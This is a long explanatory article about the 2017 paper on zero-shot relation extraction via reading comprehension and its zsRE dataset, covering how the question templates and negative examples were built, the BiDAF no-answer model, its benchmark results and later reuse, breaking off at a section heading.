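# Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension (Levy et al., 2017) and the zsRE dataset

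## Relation extraction as answering questions

*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* is a natural language processing paper by Omer Levy, Minjoon Seo, Eunsol Choi and Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington. They published it in August 2017 at CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning held that year in Vancouver. The paper's main claim is that a program that can answer simple questions about a sentence can also extract facts from it, including, to some extent, kinds of fact absent from its training data. To test this, the researchers built a dataset of more than 30 million examples, most of which pair a question with a Wikipedia sentence and the answer found in it.

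Researchers still use the dataset, mostly under the name zsRE and mostly for model editing, which means changing what a trained language model answers about a particular fact without retraining it from scratch. Jung, Son and Lim (2026) call it a standard benchmark for such work in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, and in October 2026 Cai, Wei and colleagues tested a new editing method on it in *EngramEdit*. Editing papers typically use the questions without the sentences, although the original task needs both.

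### Relations and slots

A relation is a type of fact that links two things, and researchers write it as R(x, y). For example, educated_at(Turing, Princeton) is an instance of the relation educated_at, and it means that Alan Turing studied at Princeton. The order matters because educated_at(Princeton, Turing) would mean that Princeton studied at Turing.

A knowledge base is a structured store of such facts. zsRE uses Wikidata. Freebase, an older knowledge base, held 116 million instances of 7,300 relations in the version that Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) prepared from a 2008 export for *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*. Knowledge bases of this size still have many gaps, as Nayak, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Deep Neural Approaches to Relation Triplets Extraction*. Ordinary prose contains much of the missing information.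 Relation extraction turns sentences like "Turing obtained his PhD from Princeton" into entries in the knowledge base.

Levy and colleagues study slot filling, a version of the task in which a system receives a relation, an entity and a text, and has to find the words that complete the fact, as in educated_at(Turing, ?). In the competitions that made slot filling familiar, the text was a large collection of documents, so a system had to search before it could extract anything. *Impact of Coreference Resolution on Slot Filling* (2017) describes one of these competitions, which until 2014 covered 41 relations, 25 for persons and 16 for organizations. Levy and colleagues leave out the search and work with one sentence at a time.

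A system that learns to fill slots needs labeled examples, and for a long time people labeled them by hand. The ACE collections of 2003 and 2004, a standard hand-labeled resource, contain a little under 17,000 relation instances in just over 1,000 documents. Mintz and colleagues proposed distant supervision, which uses a knowledge base to label sentences automatically. If the knowledge base contains educated_at(Turing, Princeton), a program collects sentences that mention both Turing and Princeton and treats every one as an example of educated_at. This let Mintz and colleagues draw on 1.8 million known instances of 102 relations.

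The labels are noisy. In an example from Nayak and colleagues, the sentence "Barack Obama visited Hawaii" gets the label birth_place, because the knowledge base links Obama and Hawaii by that relation and the program checks nothing else. Even so, the classifier that Mintz and colleagues trained on such data extracted 10,000 new instances, of which 67.6% were correct. Levy and colleagues rely on the same assumption to find their sentences.

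### The fixed list

Distant supervision reduced the work of labeling training data, but systems could still extract only a fixed list of relations. A conventional system chooses among the relations in its training data and represents each one as an arbitrary label, such as R17 for educated_at. The label itself contains no information about schooling, so the system can learn what it means only from the training sentences tagged with it. A label for a new relation has no such sentences, so someone must collect examples and retrain the system before it can extract that relation.

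This is a practical problem because people might want to extract far more relations than have good training data. Nayak and colleagues note that knowledge bases contain thousands of relations, but distant supervision finds enough sentences for only a small share of them, since names in a text often differ from those in the knowledge base. Some relations are missing from knowledge bases entirely.

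Two earlier lines of work had tried to avoid a fixed list of relations. In 2007 Banko, Cafarella and colleagues, in *Open Information Extraction from the Web*, objected that human labour grew in proportion to the number of target relations, and proposed having no target relations. Their system, TextRunner, made one pass over nine million web pages and took the relations from the wording of the text. From the Turing sentence, an open system of this type might extract the triple (Turing, obtained his PhD from, Princeton). It needs no examples of educated_at, but it treats "studied at", "graduated from" and "obtained his PhD from" as three separate relations, so a user who wants every instance of educated_at has to work out which phrases belong to it. Levy and colleagues wanted the same canonical answer however the text was worded.

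Universal schema, the other line, tried to connect the phrases with the knowledge base. In 2013 Riedel, Yao and colleagues, in *Relation Extraction with Matrix Factorization and Universal Schemas*, set up a large matrix with a row for each pair of entities and a column for each relation. The columns include knowledge-base relations such as educated_at as well as phrases from text. Training gives each row r and each column c a vector, v(r) and v(c), and in the simplest form of the model the probability that relation c holds for pair r is

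P = σ(v(r) · v(c)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the vectors until the observed facts score higher than the unobserved ones, and the model can then fill in cells for which it has no direct evidence. Having observed that a man named Ferguson is a historian at Harvard, the system of Riedel and colleagues infers that he is a professor there, and it does not make the opposite inference from professor to historian. Open extraction offers nothing of the kind.

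The method's weak point is a row or column with no observations. In *Generalizing to Unseen Entities and Entity Pairs with Row-less Universal Schema* (2016), Patrick Verga, Arvind Neelakantan and Andrew McCallum solved this for rows by dropping the separate vector for each pair, which let them predict relations for pairs absent from training. A new relation, however, is a new, empty column. Levy and colleagues explain that the test sentence adds this column and a few others for the phrases in the sentence, each with a single entry. None of these shares an entity with the older columns, so the rest of the matrix doesn't help. Other researchers had supplied inference rules that lead from observed phrases to hidden knowledge-base relations, but this requires some wording of each target relation to be in the training data already. If a relation doesn't appear there in any form, the only option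 left is to compare descriptions in words.

### From slot to question

Levy and colleagues turn that description into a question. They first define slot filling. The input is a relation R, an entity e and a sentence s. The output is the set A of all spans a in s for which R(e, a) holds, where a span is an unbroken run of words. If s contains no such span, the correct answer is the empty set.

In the authors' example R is occupation, e is Steve Jobs, and s reads "Steve Jobs was an American businessman, inventor, and industrial designer". The slot is occupation(Steve Jobs, ?), and the correct output is

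A = {businessman, inventor, industrial designer}.

Now let q be a question that expresses R(e, ?), here "What did Steve Jobs do for a living?". Reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a given text, which in this case is the sentence s. The correct answers to q from s are "businessman", "inventor" and "industrial designer", the same set A as before, so a program that does reading comprehension can also do relation extraction. In the Turing case the question is "Where did Turing study?", and answering "Princeton" both asserts that the relation holds and fills its slot.

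The reduction is logically simple, but it helps because the model receives a question in words instead of a label such as R17, and it has seen many of those words in questions about other relations. The answer to a "who" question is a person whether the relation is spouse or film director, and a model can learn this from the relations it has data for. The reduction also connects relation extraction to reading comprehension, a field that was advancing quickly in 2017. Levy and colleagues expected any improvement in reading models to carry over to extraction, and they could adapt an existing model, BiDAF, instead of designing their own.

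Someone still has to write the questions. For earlier datasets, people wrote a question for each individual fact, so a dataset twice as large costs twice as much. Simple QA (2015) has roughly 100,000 questions, each written for a single Freebase fact, and InfoboxQA (2016) has 15,000.

Levy and colleagues had annotators write questions for whole relations rather than for individual facts such as occupation(Steve Jobs, ?). An annotator turns occupation(x, ?) into the question template "What did x do for a living?", and a program then replaces x with Steve Jobs, Angela Merkel or any other entity whose occupation is in the data. Levy and colleagues call this schema querification, because the annotator works on the schema, the list of relations. A single template can cover a relation with a thousand instances, which would otherwise require a thousand questions. Adding a second or third template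 gives more variety for equally little work. With about ten templates for each of 120 relations, they built a dataset 300 times the size of Simple QA.

That figure calls for a little caution because it compares numbers of examples. The 30 million examples come from about 1,200 question templates, so each wording recurs about 25,000 times on average, with different names and sentences. Simple QA is far smaller, but a person phrased each of its questions separately. The repetition may do little harm when training a model to find answers in many different sentences, but it teaches the model less about the ways people ask questions.

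### A relation defined at test time

In the zero-shot setting, the model trains on labelled examples of N relations and is then tested on a new relation, R(N+1), for which it has seen no labelled sentences or questions. The only information it receives about the new relation is one or more question templates, which someone can write after training. The individual words in those questions may already be familiar to the model.

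"Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension" uses the example of deciphered(x, y), a relation too specialised for common knowledge bases. To extract it from a text containing "Turing and colleagues came up with a method for efficiently deciphering the Enigma", a user writes the template "Which code did x break?" or, in the other direction, "Who cracked y?". The system replaces the variable with candidate entities and runs each resulting question on every sentence of the document. If the model answers "Which code did Turing break?" with "the Enigma", the system records deciphered(Turing, the Enigma). It records nothing if the model returns no answer.

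This example is hard because the question uses the verb "break" where the sentence has "deciphering", and the word "code" does not occur in the sentence. Training on occupations and spouses does not directly help with either mismatch, so the model has to rely on whatever general information about word meaning it has. The procedure could also require a lot of computation, since the number of questions grows with the number of sentences times the number of candidates. Levy and colleagues suggest using the knowledge base to narrow the candidates, for instance to people whose recorded occupation is cryptographer or to things recorded as a kind of cipher, but they did not build this step.

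A programmer who wants a new kind of fact can ask for it with an English question, without extending a schema or labeling data. Levy et al. say a sentence with a gap in it, such as "Turing broke the code ___", would work almost as well.

The question has to be worded precisely, though, which is harder than it looks. The paper's templates for educated_at include "In which university did x study?" and "Where did x graduate from?". A sentence saying that Steve Jobs dropped out of Reed College answers the first question but not the second, although both represent the same relation. Training examples for a relation can compensate for such differences, but in the zero-shot setting the question alone defines the relation. A careless wording therefore defines a different relation than its writer intended.

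The reduction also assumes that the answer appears in a single sentence, in words that can be copied out. "He obtained his PhD from Princeton" is useless for a question about Turing until something has established who "he" is. A model that reads one sentence at a time also can't combine weak evidence from two sentences. Mintz and colleagues give the example of Steven Spielberg and *Saving Private Ryan*. A sentence about "Spielberg's film" leaves open whether he directed, wrote or produced it, and a sentence with "directed by" may not make clear that the thing directed is a film. Their classifier pooled the evidence from all sentences that mention a pair of entities, so it could infer from the two together that Spielberg directed the film.

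The model must also return the empty set when the sentence contains no answer. Most sentences that mention Turing don't mention codes, but the model is asked "Which code did Turing break?" about all of them. If it always gave its best guess, it would add a false fact to the knowledge base nearly every time. Reading-comprehension models at the time did always guess, because researchers were developing them on SQuAD, a dataset in which every question has an answer in the text. Levy and colleagues therefore had to change the model and train it on data in which many questions have no answer.

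## How the dataset was built

Levy and colleagues built the dataset by combining a very large set of automatically collected sentences with a small set of human-written question templates. The sentences came from WikiReading, a dataset Google researchers had published the year before.

### Finding a sentence for each fact

Hewlett, Lacoste and colleagues built the WikiReading dataset (*WIKIREADING*, 2016) by replacing the entity that each Wikidata fact describes with the text of that entity's Wikipedia article. For example, the fact country(Folkart Towers, Turkey) became the article on the Folkart Towers, the relation "country" and the answer "Turkey". The dataset has more than 18 million instances from 4.7 million articles, roughly 80% of the English Wikipedia.

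A model tested on WikiReading has to produce the answer from the article, even when the exact answer doesn't appear there. For example, the Folkart Towers article begins by placing the buildings in a "Turkish city", and the model has to infer the answer "Turkey". The exact answer appears in the article for only 45.6% of instances.

Levy and colleagues needed answers that a model could copy from a single sentence. For each fact, their program took the first sentence in the article that contained both the entity and the answer. This excludes more than half of WikiReading, as well as any fact whose two parts never occur in the same sentence. The program then merged answers that shared a relation, an entity and a sentence. For example, the airline UTair has two hubs in the data, Khanty-Mansiysk Airport and Roshchino International Airport, which form a single answer set because one sentence mentions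 both.

Taking the first suitable sentence makes the text rather uniform. Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning datasets, displays a hundred rows of the released data. In these rows, most of the sentences that contain an answer are the openings of articles, such as "YaST is implemented in the Ruby programming language" or "Alfred Kurella was a German author". Training on such sentences gives a model few examples of facts mentioned in passing, like the deciphering of the Enigma in a sentence about Turing and his colleagues.

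### Writing the templates

At this point each example had a relation, an entity, a sentence and a set of answers, but no question. Levy and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to write question templates. The workers had to understand what a relation meant and find varied ways to ask about it.

A worker saw four sentences for the same relation, with the variable x in place of the entity and the answers underlined. The worker had to write a question about x whose answer in every sentence was exactly the underlined words. One of the sentences for country(x, ?) was "x, the capital of Mexico, is the most populous city in North America", with "Mexico" underlined. "Where is x?" fails because "North America" would also be a correct answer, whereas "In which country is x?" can only be answered with "Mexico". Having four sentences also rules out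 questions that are too narrow, such as "Which country has x as its capital?", which works for Mexico City but not for the mountain range in another of the sentences.

Each worker wrote three templates for a set of four sentences. Levy and colleagues drew three such sets for every relation and gave each set to three workers. They ran the procedure twice, once showing the relation's name and once hiding it. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible templates per relation, of which about 40 were unique.

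Hiding the relation's name probably made the questions more varied, since a worker who sees the word "country" is likely to use it in the question. Morales, Premtoon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Answer Questions from Wikipedia Infoboxes*, dealt with the same problem differently when they made InfoboxQA. They asked for two questions about each row of an infobox, the summary table in a Wikipedia article. They expected at least one question to reuse the row's wording, and thought that asking for a second would push people towards another phrasing. When the name is hidden, however, a worker may guess the wrong relation.

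### Checking the templates

Other workers then tested the templates. For each one, Levy and colleagues sampled new sentences, replaced x with the entity's name, and asked workers to answer the resulting question from the sentence or mark it as unanswerable. Workers had to answer a template's questions correctly in at least 6 of 10 cases, with an average F1 of at least 0.75, for it to be kept.

F1 here measures how many words the worker's answer shares with the recorded one. Precision P is the share of the worker's words that are in the recorded answer, recall R is the share of the recorded words that the worker gave, and

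F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In one released example, the recorded programming language of a web framework is "Lisp", although the sentence contains "Common Lisp". Someone who answered "Common Lisp" would have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.67. Because scores are averaged, a template can be kept despite a few partial matches like this one.

Levy and colleagues put 178 relations through the two phases. Workers wrote about 40 unique templates per relation, or some 7,100 in total, and about one in six of these (1,192) made it into the dataset. Those templates covered 120 relations, and the other 58 had no usable template.

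The program then combined each template with every entity-sentence pair for its relation, producing the 30 million examples. Since each relation has about ten templates, these examples probably come from around three million different combinations of entity, relation and sentence.

The two phases cost about $1,250, or a little over a dollar for each template kept. The templates yielded about 30 million examples. Paying people to write a separate question for each example would have cost $300,000, even at one cent per question.

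Writing a question for each fact took more work, but it made the questions more varied. In *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015) describe how they built Simple QA, which they call SimpleQuestions. They sampled facts so that common relations came up less often than they otherwise would, and told the question writers to vary their phrasing for similar facts. InfoboxQA averages 20 questions for each kind of infobox row, twice Levy and colleagues' ten templates per relation, although InfoboxQA is about 2,000 times smaller than their dataset. The ten templates can also be very alike. Three of those for the relation screenwriter are "Who directed x?", "Which person directed x?" and "The person that directed x was what?"

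### Questions without an answer

All of these examples have an answer in the sentence. Levy and colleagues added more than two million negative examples to teach a model when to return nothing. Each negative example pairs a question with a sentence that does not answer it.

To pair questions with sentences that don't answer them, Levy and colleagues kept the entity and changed the relation. For example, they matched "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" with a sentence about her occupation, which describes her as a German politician and Chancellor. If they had used random sentences, a model could have rejected a sentence simply because it didn't mention the entity. Here the name matches, so the model has to detect that the sentence contains nothing about a marriage. This is still a fairly easy case, since the sentence doesn't name anyone else whom a model could mistake for her husband.

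The idea for the negative examples, which pair a question with a sentence that does not answer it, came from InfoboxQA. Morales and colleagues had used all the other rows of an infobox as wrong answers to a question about one row. That is fairly safe because each row has its own label and usually holds a different fact. A Wikipedia sentence often states several facts, so a sentence chosen for one relation can easily answer a question about another. Levy and colleagues therefore had the program check that the sentence did not contain the answer, but it could only look for answers recorded in its own data.

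### The released files

The data are plain text files with one example per line and tab-separated columns. The first four columns contain the relation, the question template, the entity and the sentence, and any further columns contain answers. A line with only four columns is a negative example. The template has "XXX" in place of the entity's name. The project page by Levy and colleagues lists the entity before the template, but in the files the template comes first.

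The full dataset is a 1.3 GB download. Levy and colleagues also released three benchmarks, which test a model on entities, question templates or relations that were not in its training data. The main benchmark, for unseen relations, has ten separate splits of the data into training, development and test sets. Negative examples are much more common in this benchmark than in the full dataset, and make up about half of the hundred rows of it that Hugging Face displays.

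Hugging Face's loading script for zsRE merges the ten training sets into one set of 8.4 million rows and the ten test sets into one of 120,000. A relation held out for testing in one split can be a training relation in another, so a model trained and tested on the merged sets is no longer doing a zero-shot task.

### Errors that come with the method

The data have the usual noise of distant supervision. In one released example, the question is which languages François Garasse was fluent in, and the answer is "French", taken from a sentence that calls him "a French Jesuit polemicist". The answer is presumably true, but "French" in that sentence refers to his nationality.

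Such errors can be very common in other data. *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021) checked 9,744 sentences by hand and found wrong labels for about 53% of entity pairs in the test portion of NYT10, a widely used distant-supervision dataset made from news text. The rate is probably much lower in zsRE, because each sentence comes from an encyclopedia article about the entity in question. Such an article mostly states facts about its subject, while news stories mention people and places together for many reasons.

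The sentences also misled the people who wrote the questions. One template for "languages spoken or written" is "What is the nationality of birth of x?", and one for "native language" is "Which was the nationality of x?" A worker who saw four sentences with words like "French" and "Dutch" underlined could reasonably conclude that the relation was nationality. The check was unlikely to catch this because its sentences came from the same source, so someone who answered "French" to a question about nationality would match the recorded answer and the template would pass.

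The "Who directed x?" templates for screenwriter probably arose in the same way, since many directors write their own films. Percy Adlon both directed and co-wrote *Salmonberries*, so for that film the correct answer to the question matches the recorded one. The sentence about the western *Perché uccidi ancora* names two directors, José Antonio de la Loma and Edoardo Mulargia, but only Mulargia is in the answer set. The film editor relation also has the template "Who directed x?", and one of its examples pairs the question with a sentence stating that Quentin Tarantino directed *Death Proof*. This example is marked as having no answer, so a model that reads both the question and the sentence correctly will get it wrong.

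Mistakes like these matter most in the zero-shot setting, and they can also make the test too easy. If director is a training relation and screenwriter is held out, the model may have been trained on "Who directed x?" thousands of times before it is tested on the supposedly new relation.

Gaps in Wikidata cause a different problem. If a fact is missing there, the program cannot detect that a sentence states it, and may use the sentence as a negative example. The released data mark "Is Phosphaticola a genus or species?" as unanswerable from a sentence that begins "Phosphaticola is a genus of moth". They also mark a question about which league the Mexican football club Cruz Azul plays in as unanswerable, although the sentence mentions Liga MX.

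Data labeled by distant supervision may have more missing facts than false ones. In *Zero-shot Triplet Extraction by Template Infilling* (2022), annotators checked 1,000 facts that a model had extracted from WikiZSL, another dataset labeled this way. They found 24 listed in the dataset without support in the text, and 103 supported by the text but missing from the dataset. The facts were the model's top predictions, not a random sample, so these counts don't give an error rate for WikiZSL or for Levy and colleagues' dataset. But they suggest that some answers that lower a model's measured precision are correct.

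## The model and its three tests

The system uses BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow), a reading comprehension model that Minjoon Seo, one of the paper's four authors, had published with other colleagues a year earlier. Levy and colleagues changed its last step so that it could return no answer, then tested it on their three benchmarks.

### How BiDAF picks an answer

BiDAF turns every word of a question and a text into a vector. Part of the vector comes from GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together, and part comes from the word's letters. A recurrent network then runs over the words in both directions, so each word's vector also reflects the words around it.

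The next step, attention, compares the text with the question by computing a similarity score for every pair of text word and question word. The model uses these scores to give each text word a mixture of the question words, weighted towards the most relevant ones, so that "graduated" might draw mainly on "study". In the other direction, it picks out the text words that closely match some word of the question. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, found that the full model's F1 on SQuAD fell from 77.3 to 67.7 without the first direction and to 73.7 without the second.

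Finally, BiDAF gives each word i a start score and an end score, which indicate how well the word would do as the first or last word of the answer. Softmax turns the start scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_start(i) = exp(start(i)) / Σ_k exp(start(k)),

where the sum runs over all the words in the text. The end scores get the same treatment. The probability of the span from word i to word j is p_start(i) × p_end(j), and the model returns the span with the highest product.

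Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If every start score drops by five, the probabilities stay the same, so a sentence full of bad candidates can get the same probabilities as a sentence full of good ones. BiDAF always returns the most probable span, even if every candidate is bad. It also returns only one span, although the slot-filling task asks for every correct one, such as all three of Steve Jobs's occupations.

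### A threshold for giving no answer

Levy and colleagues added one number, a bias b, to the end of both lists of scores. It acts as the score of an imaginary extra word that stands for "no answer", and the model learns its value during training along with everything else. Softmax now runs over the real words and the extra entry together. The probability of no answer is the product of the two extra entries:

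P(no answer) = p_start(extra) × p_end(extra).

Call the two softmax denominators Z1 and Z2. Then

P(span from i to j) = exp(start(i) + end(j)) / (Z1 · Z2),

P(no answer) = exp(2b) / (Z1 · Z2).

The denominators are the same, so the comparison depends only on the exponents, and the model abstains when the best span's start and end scores add up to less than 2b.

Suppose that the question is "Where did Turing study?", the sentence is "Turing attended Princeton", b is 1, and "Turing" and "attended" have start and end scores of 0. If "Princeton" has start and end scores of 3, the sum is 6, which is above 2b, so the model answers "Princeton". That answer has a probability of 0.66, against 0.01 for no answer. If both scores are 0.5, the sum is 1 and the model returns no answer, which has a probability of 0.18, against 0.07 for "Princeton". The original BiDAF would answer "Princeton" both times,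 because no other span scores higher.

The bias thus makes the absolute size of the scores matter. All questions share the same b, so the model can abstain more often on an unfamiliar relation only if its scores are lower. A user can also set a minimum probability for every answer, which trades some recall for precision. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, call the modified model BiDAF-No-Answer and report an F1 of 62.1 on SQuAD 2.0, whose test set has roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

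### Scoring and competitors

An answer counts as correct if its words match those of the recorded answer, ignoring word order, capitals, punctuation and articles. Precision is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers the system returned. Recall is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions that have an answer, and F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two. This F1 is stricter than the one used to check the templates, which gave partial credit for shared words.

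*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) points out that this measure gives no credit for correctly declining to answer. Answering an unanswerable question, however, lowers precision. Levy and colleagues used one negative example for every positive one, in both training and testing. A system that found every existing answer but never abstained would therefore have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67.

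They compared five variants of their model, which differ in how they describe the relation:

- The relation label variant receives an arbitrary code such as R17 in place of a question.
- The relation name variant receives the name in words, such as "educated at".
- The single template variant sees only one question template per relation during training.
- The multiple templates variant trains on the full range of questions.
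- The question ensemble asks three differently worded questions about each test example and takes the answer with the highest total confidence.

Levy and colleagues also tested three outside systems. The simplest picks a random named entity from the sentence, leaving out any that appear in the question. The RNN Labeler, which Hewlett and colleagues had tried on WikiReading, estimates the probability that each word belongs to the answer and joins neighbouring words that score above a threshold. The third is a conventional relation extractor from Miwa and Bansal's *End-to-End Relation Extraction using LSTMs on Sequences and Tree Structures* (2016). It first finds the entities in a sentence and then assigns each pair a relation from a fixed set of labels, using both word order and the grammatical links between words. Levy and colleagues retrained it on their data.

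The table gives F1 scores for the first and third tests. Only the multiple templates variant took the second.

| System | Unseen entities | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| Random named entity | 14.85 | 12.23 |
| RNN Labeler | 62.40 | 7.97 |
| Miwa and Bansal | 72.87 | 0.00 |
| Relation label | 90.29 | 4.32 |
| Relation name | 89.60 | 33.40 |
| Single template | 75.84 | 33.90 |
| Multiple templates | 89.44 | 39.61 |
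| Question ensemble | 89.80 | 41.11 |

These scores are from 2017, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even a small language model reached 58.9 on the unseen-relation test in *Weakly-Supervised Questions for Zero-Shot Relation Extraction* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2023).

### Unseen entities

The first test is ordinary relation extraction. Levy and colleagues trained the model on a million examples and tested it on 10,000. They split the data by entity, so all examples about Alan Turing might be in the training set and all those about Steve Jobs in the test set. The test sentences are also new, since they come from each entity's own article, but the relations are the same as in training.

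With multiple templates, BiDAF had an F1 of 89.44. Miwa and Bansal's extractor had an F1 of 72.87. It was usually right when it answered (96% precision) but missed many facts (59% recall). It may have missed them partly because it has to detect both entities before it can consider a relation between them, while BiDAF is given one of them in the question.

The relation label did slightly better than the questions, at 90.29. This makes sense when every test relation has appeared in training. A million examples over 120 relations is roughly 8,000 per relation, and every educated_at example contains the same code, R17. The model can attach everything it learns about the relation to that code. With questions, it also has to learn that ten or so different wordings call for the same answer, which has no benefit here. The single-template variant did much worse, at 75.84, and Levy and colleagues suspect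 that it had not learned enough paraphrases.

They also examined 50 of the errors made with multiple templates. They attributed 36% to the annotation, mostly to facts missing from Wikidata, and 42% to inexact spans, where the model found the right place but took too many or too few words. Only 18% were clearly model errors. The sample is small, but it suggests that a better model could not have scored much higher, because most of the errors came from the data or the strict scoring.

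### Unseen phrasings

For the second test, Levy and colleagues held back one question template per relation. For example, "What is x's job?" might appear only in the test set, while the model trained on "What did x do for a living?" and other questions about occupations. They repeated this with ten splits of the data.

To isolate the effect of wording, they reran the same test examples with familiar templates in place of the new ones. F1 was 86.63 with the familiar templates and 83.10 with the new ones, a loss of 3.5 points. The model was somewhat more likely to miss an answer when the wording was new, with recall falling from 86.5% to 81.9%, while precision fell by a little over two points.

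The result is encouraging for users who want to query the system in their own words, but the test is probably easier than real use. The same pool of crowd workers wrote both the training templates and the new ones, and a model trained on "Who directed x?" has to generalize very little to answer "Which person directed x?" In their conference talk, Levy and colleagues illustrated the idea with "Which university awarded Noam Chomsky a PhD?" That question differs more from "Where did x study?" than many of the held-out templates probably did from the most similar training templates.

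### Unseen relations

The third test is the zero-shot one. In each of its ten splits, Levy and colleagues used 84 of the 120 relations for training, 12 for development and 24 for testing. Each training set has 840,000 examples, or 10,000 per relation, and each test set has 12,000.

F1 fell to 39.61 with multiple templates. Precision was 43.6% and recall 36.5%, which makes the model far too unreliable for adding facts to a knowledge base without a check. The F1 score is still more than three times that of random guessing, on relations that the conventional extractor could not handle at all. Mitchell and Riedel later reproduced the result, getting an F1 of 0.39 when they trained the same model on the same data.

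The relation-label model, which scored best in the first test, fell to 4.32 because the code for a held-out relation never occurs in training, so the model can't learn what it means. It rarely answered, and its recall was about 2.5%. Random guessing did better because a name picked at random from the sentence is sometimes right. Miwa and Bansal's system scored zero because its list of possible outputs doesn't include the new relations.

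Words avoid this problem because they occur in many relations and have GloVe vectors from the start. Even the relation name alone raised F1 to 33.40. Using a full question raised it only to 33.90 when the model had trained on one template per relation. Training on many templates produced a larger gain, and asking three questions at test time added another 1.5 points. The results therefore support describing relations in words, and varying the wording, more than they support phrasing the descriptions as questions. Levy and colleagues had similarly suggested that a sentence with a gap would work almost as well as a question.

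### What the model relied on

To find out how the model could extract relations it had not seen in training, Levy and colleagues examined 100 random test examples by hand, 60 with an answer and 40 without.

For the 60 with an answer, they looked for the most important clue in each. Sometimes it was the wording of the relation. In their talk, they gave the question "Who started the Furstenberg China Factory?", where the sentence says that Johann Georg founded it, so the model needs to connect "started" with "founded". In other cases the clue was the type of answer. "When was the Snow Hawk released?" is paired with a sentence that begins "The Snow Hawk is a 1925 film". The sentence doesn't mention a release, but a "when" question needs a date, and 1925 is an obvious candidate.

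Type clues were the more common of the two, at 58% against 42%. Levy et al. also sorted the clues by how much a model could learn about them from other relations. About a sixth were verbatim, meaning that the sentence repeated part of the question. A third were general, like the link between "when" and dates, which helps with both birthdays and film releases. The other half were specific to the relation. For example, to answer a question about which constellation a star belongs to, a model needs some idea of what constellation names look like, which it won't learn from training on spouses and occupations.

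The model got 73% of the examples right when the main clue was a general answer type, but only 18% when the type was specific to the relation. Accuracy showed no clear pattern when the clue was the wording of the relation. Levy and colleagues concluded that the model had learned general answer types from its many training relations, and that its ability to match paraphrases probably came from the GloVe vectors.

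These percentages come from very few examples, about 11 out of 15 for the 73% and about 3 out of 17 for the 18%. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but either figure could easily be 20 points off. If the pattern holds, a zero-shot system would probably do worse on specialised relations like deciphered(x, y), which are the ones people would most need it for, because a question that begins "Which code" calls for a type of answer that common relations rarely involve.

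Of the 40 examples without an answer, 14 had a sentence containing a distractor, which is a wrong answer of the right type. For example, "Who is John McCain married to?" has no answer in a sentence about McCain choosing Sarah Palin as a running mate, but a model that looks only for a person's name could answer "Sarah Palin". The model wrongly answered 2 of the 14 questions with a distractor and 1 of the other 26.

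Three mistakes are too few to show that distractors made the task harder for this model. The sample does show that many of the negative examples were easy, since 26 of the 40 (65%) contained nothing of the right type. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from half to four fifths. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite the 65% as a weakness of the dataset.

### When most sentences have no answer

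The equal numbers of positive and negative examples also make precision look better than it would be in use, where nearly all sentences a system reads contain no answer. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns more generally that a test set overstates precision if it has a smaller share of negatives than the real data.

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives a formula for a classifier that chooses between two classes. Recall depends only on the positives and stays the same, while each additional negative is another chance for a false answer. BiDAF can also give a wrong answer to a question that has a right one, so the calculation here needs one more term. With n negatives for every positive,

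precision = C / (C + W + nF),

where C is the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly, W is the share that it answers wrongly, and F is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers at all.

The following is an illustration, not a result from the paper. C is the recall, 0.365. F is 3/40, or 0.075, if the hand-checked sample is typical. For precision to be 43.6% when n is 1, W must be about 0.40. Now suppose that there are ten negatives for every positive. The false answers to unanswerable questions rise from 0.075 to 0.75 per answerable question, and precision falls from about 44% to

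0.365 / (0.365 + 0.40 + 0.75) ≈ 24%.

F1 would drop from about 40 to about 29, although the model is unchanged. These numbers are rough because they depend on those three mistakes in 40. A real document could easily have a hundred irrelevant sentences for each relevant one, and precision would then be about 4% under the same assumptions. A stricter confidence threshold would recover some of the precision but lower recall even further.

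## How others received and reused the dataset

In 2018, one group adopted the paper's no-answer model but criticised the dataset's negative examples, and another reused the whole unseen-relations benchmark. Later users changed the data much more.

### SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD had no unanswerable questions, so Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowd workers write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. SQuAD 2.0 combines these with the original questions.

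Each new question had to be relevant to its paragraph, since a model could otherwise spot the unanswerable ones by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and a model that looks for the nearest name of a law will wrongly answer with the 1940 act.

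The negatives of 2017 mostly meet the first requirement, but most of those that Levy and colleagues checked by hand fail the second.

The no-answer model was one of three baselines for SQuAD 2.0. Its F1 of 62.1 was 15 points below the score of the same kind of model on the earlier SQuAD. The score is less impressive given that SQuAD 2.0 gives full credit for correctly declining to answer, so a program that never answers gets 48.9. People get 89.5.

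Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested the model on negatives generated automatically from SQuAD. Its F1 was 76.6 when questions were paired with other paragraphs from the same article, and 84.8 when names, numbers or other words in the questions were swapped. On the SQuAD 2.0 development set, it was only 62.6. The automatic negatives were therefore easier for the model than those that people had written to mislead it. This supports the criticism of the 2017 data, although Rajpurkar and colleagues did not run the same comparison on the 2017 negatives.

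### The Natural Language Decathlon

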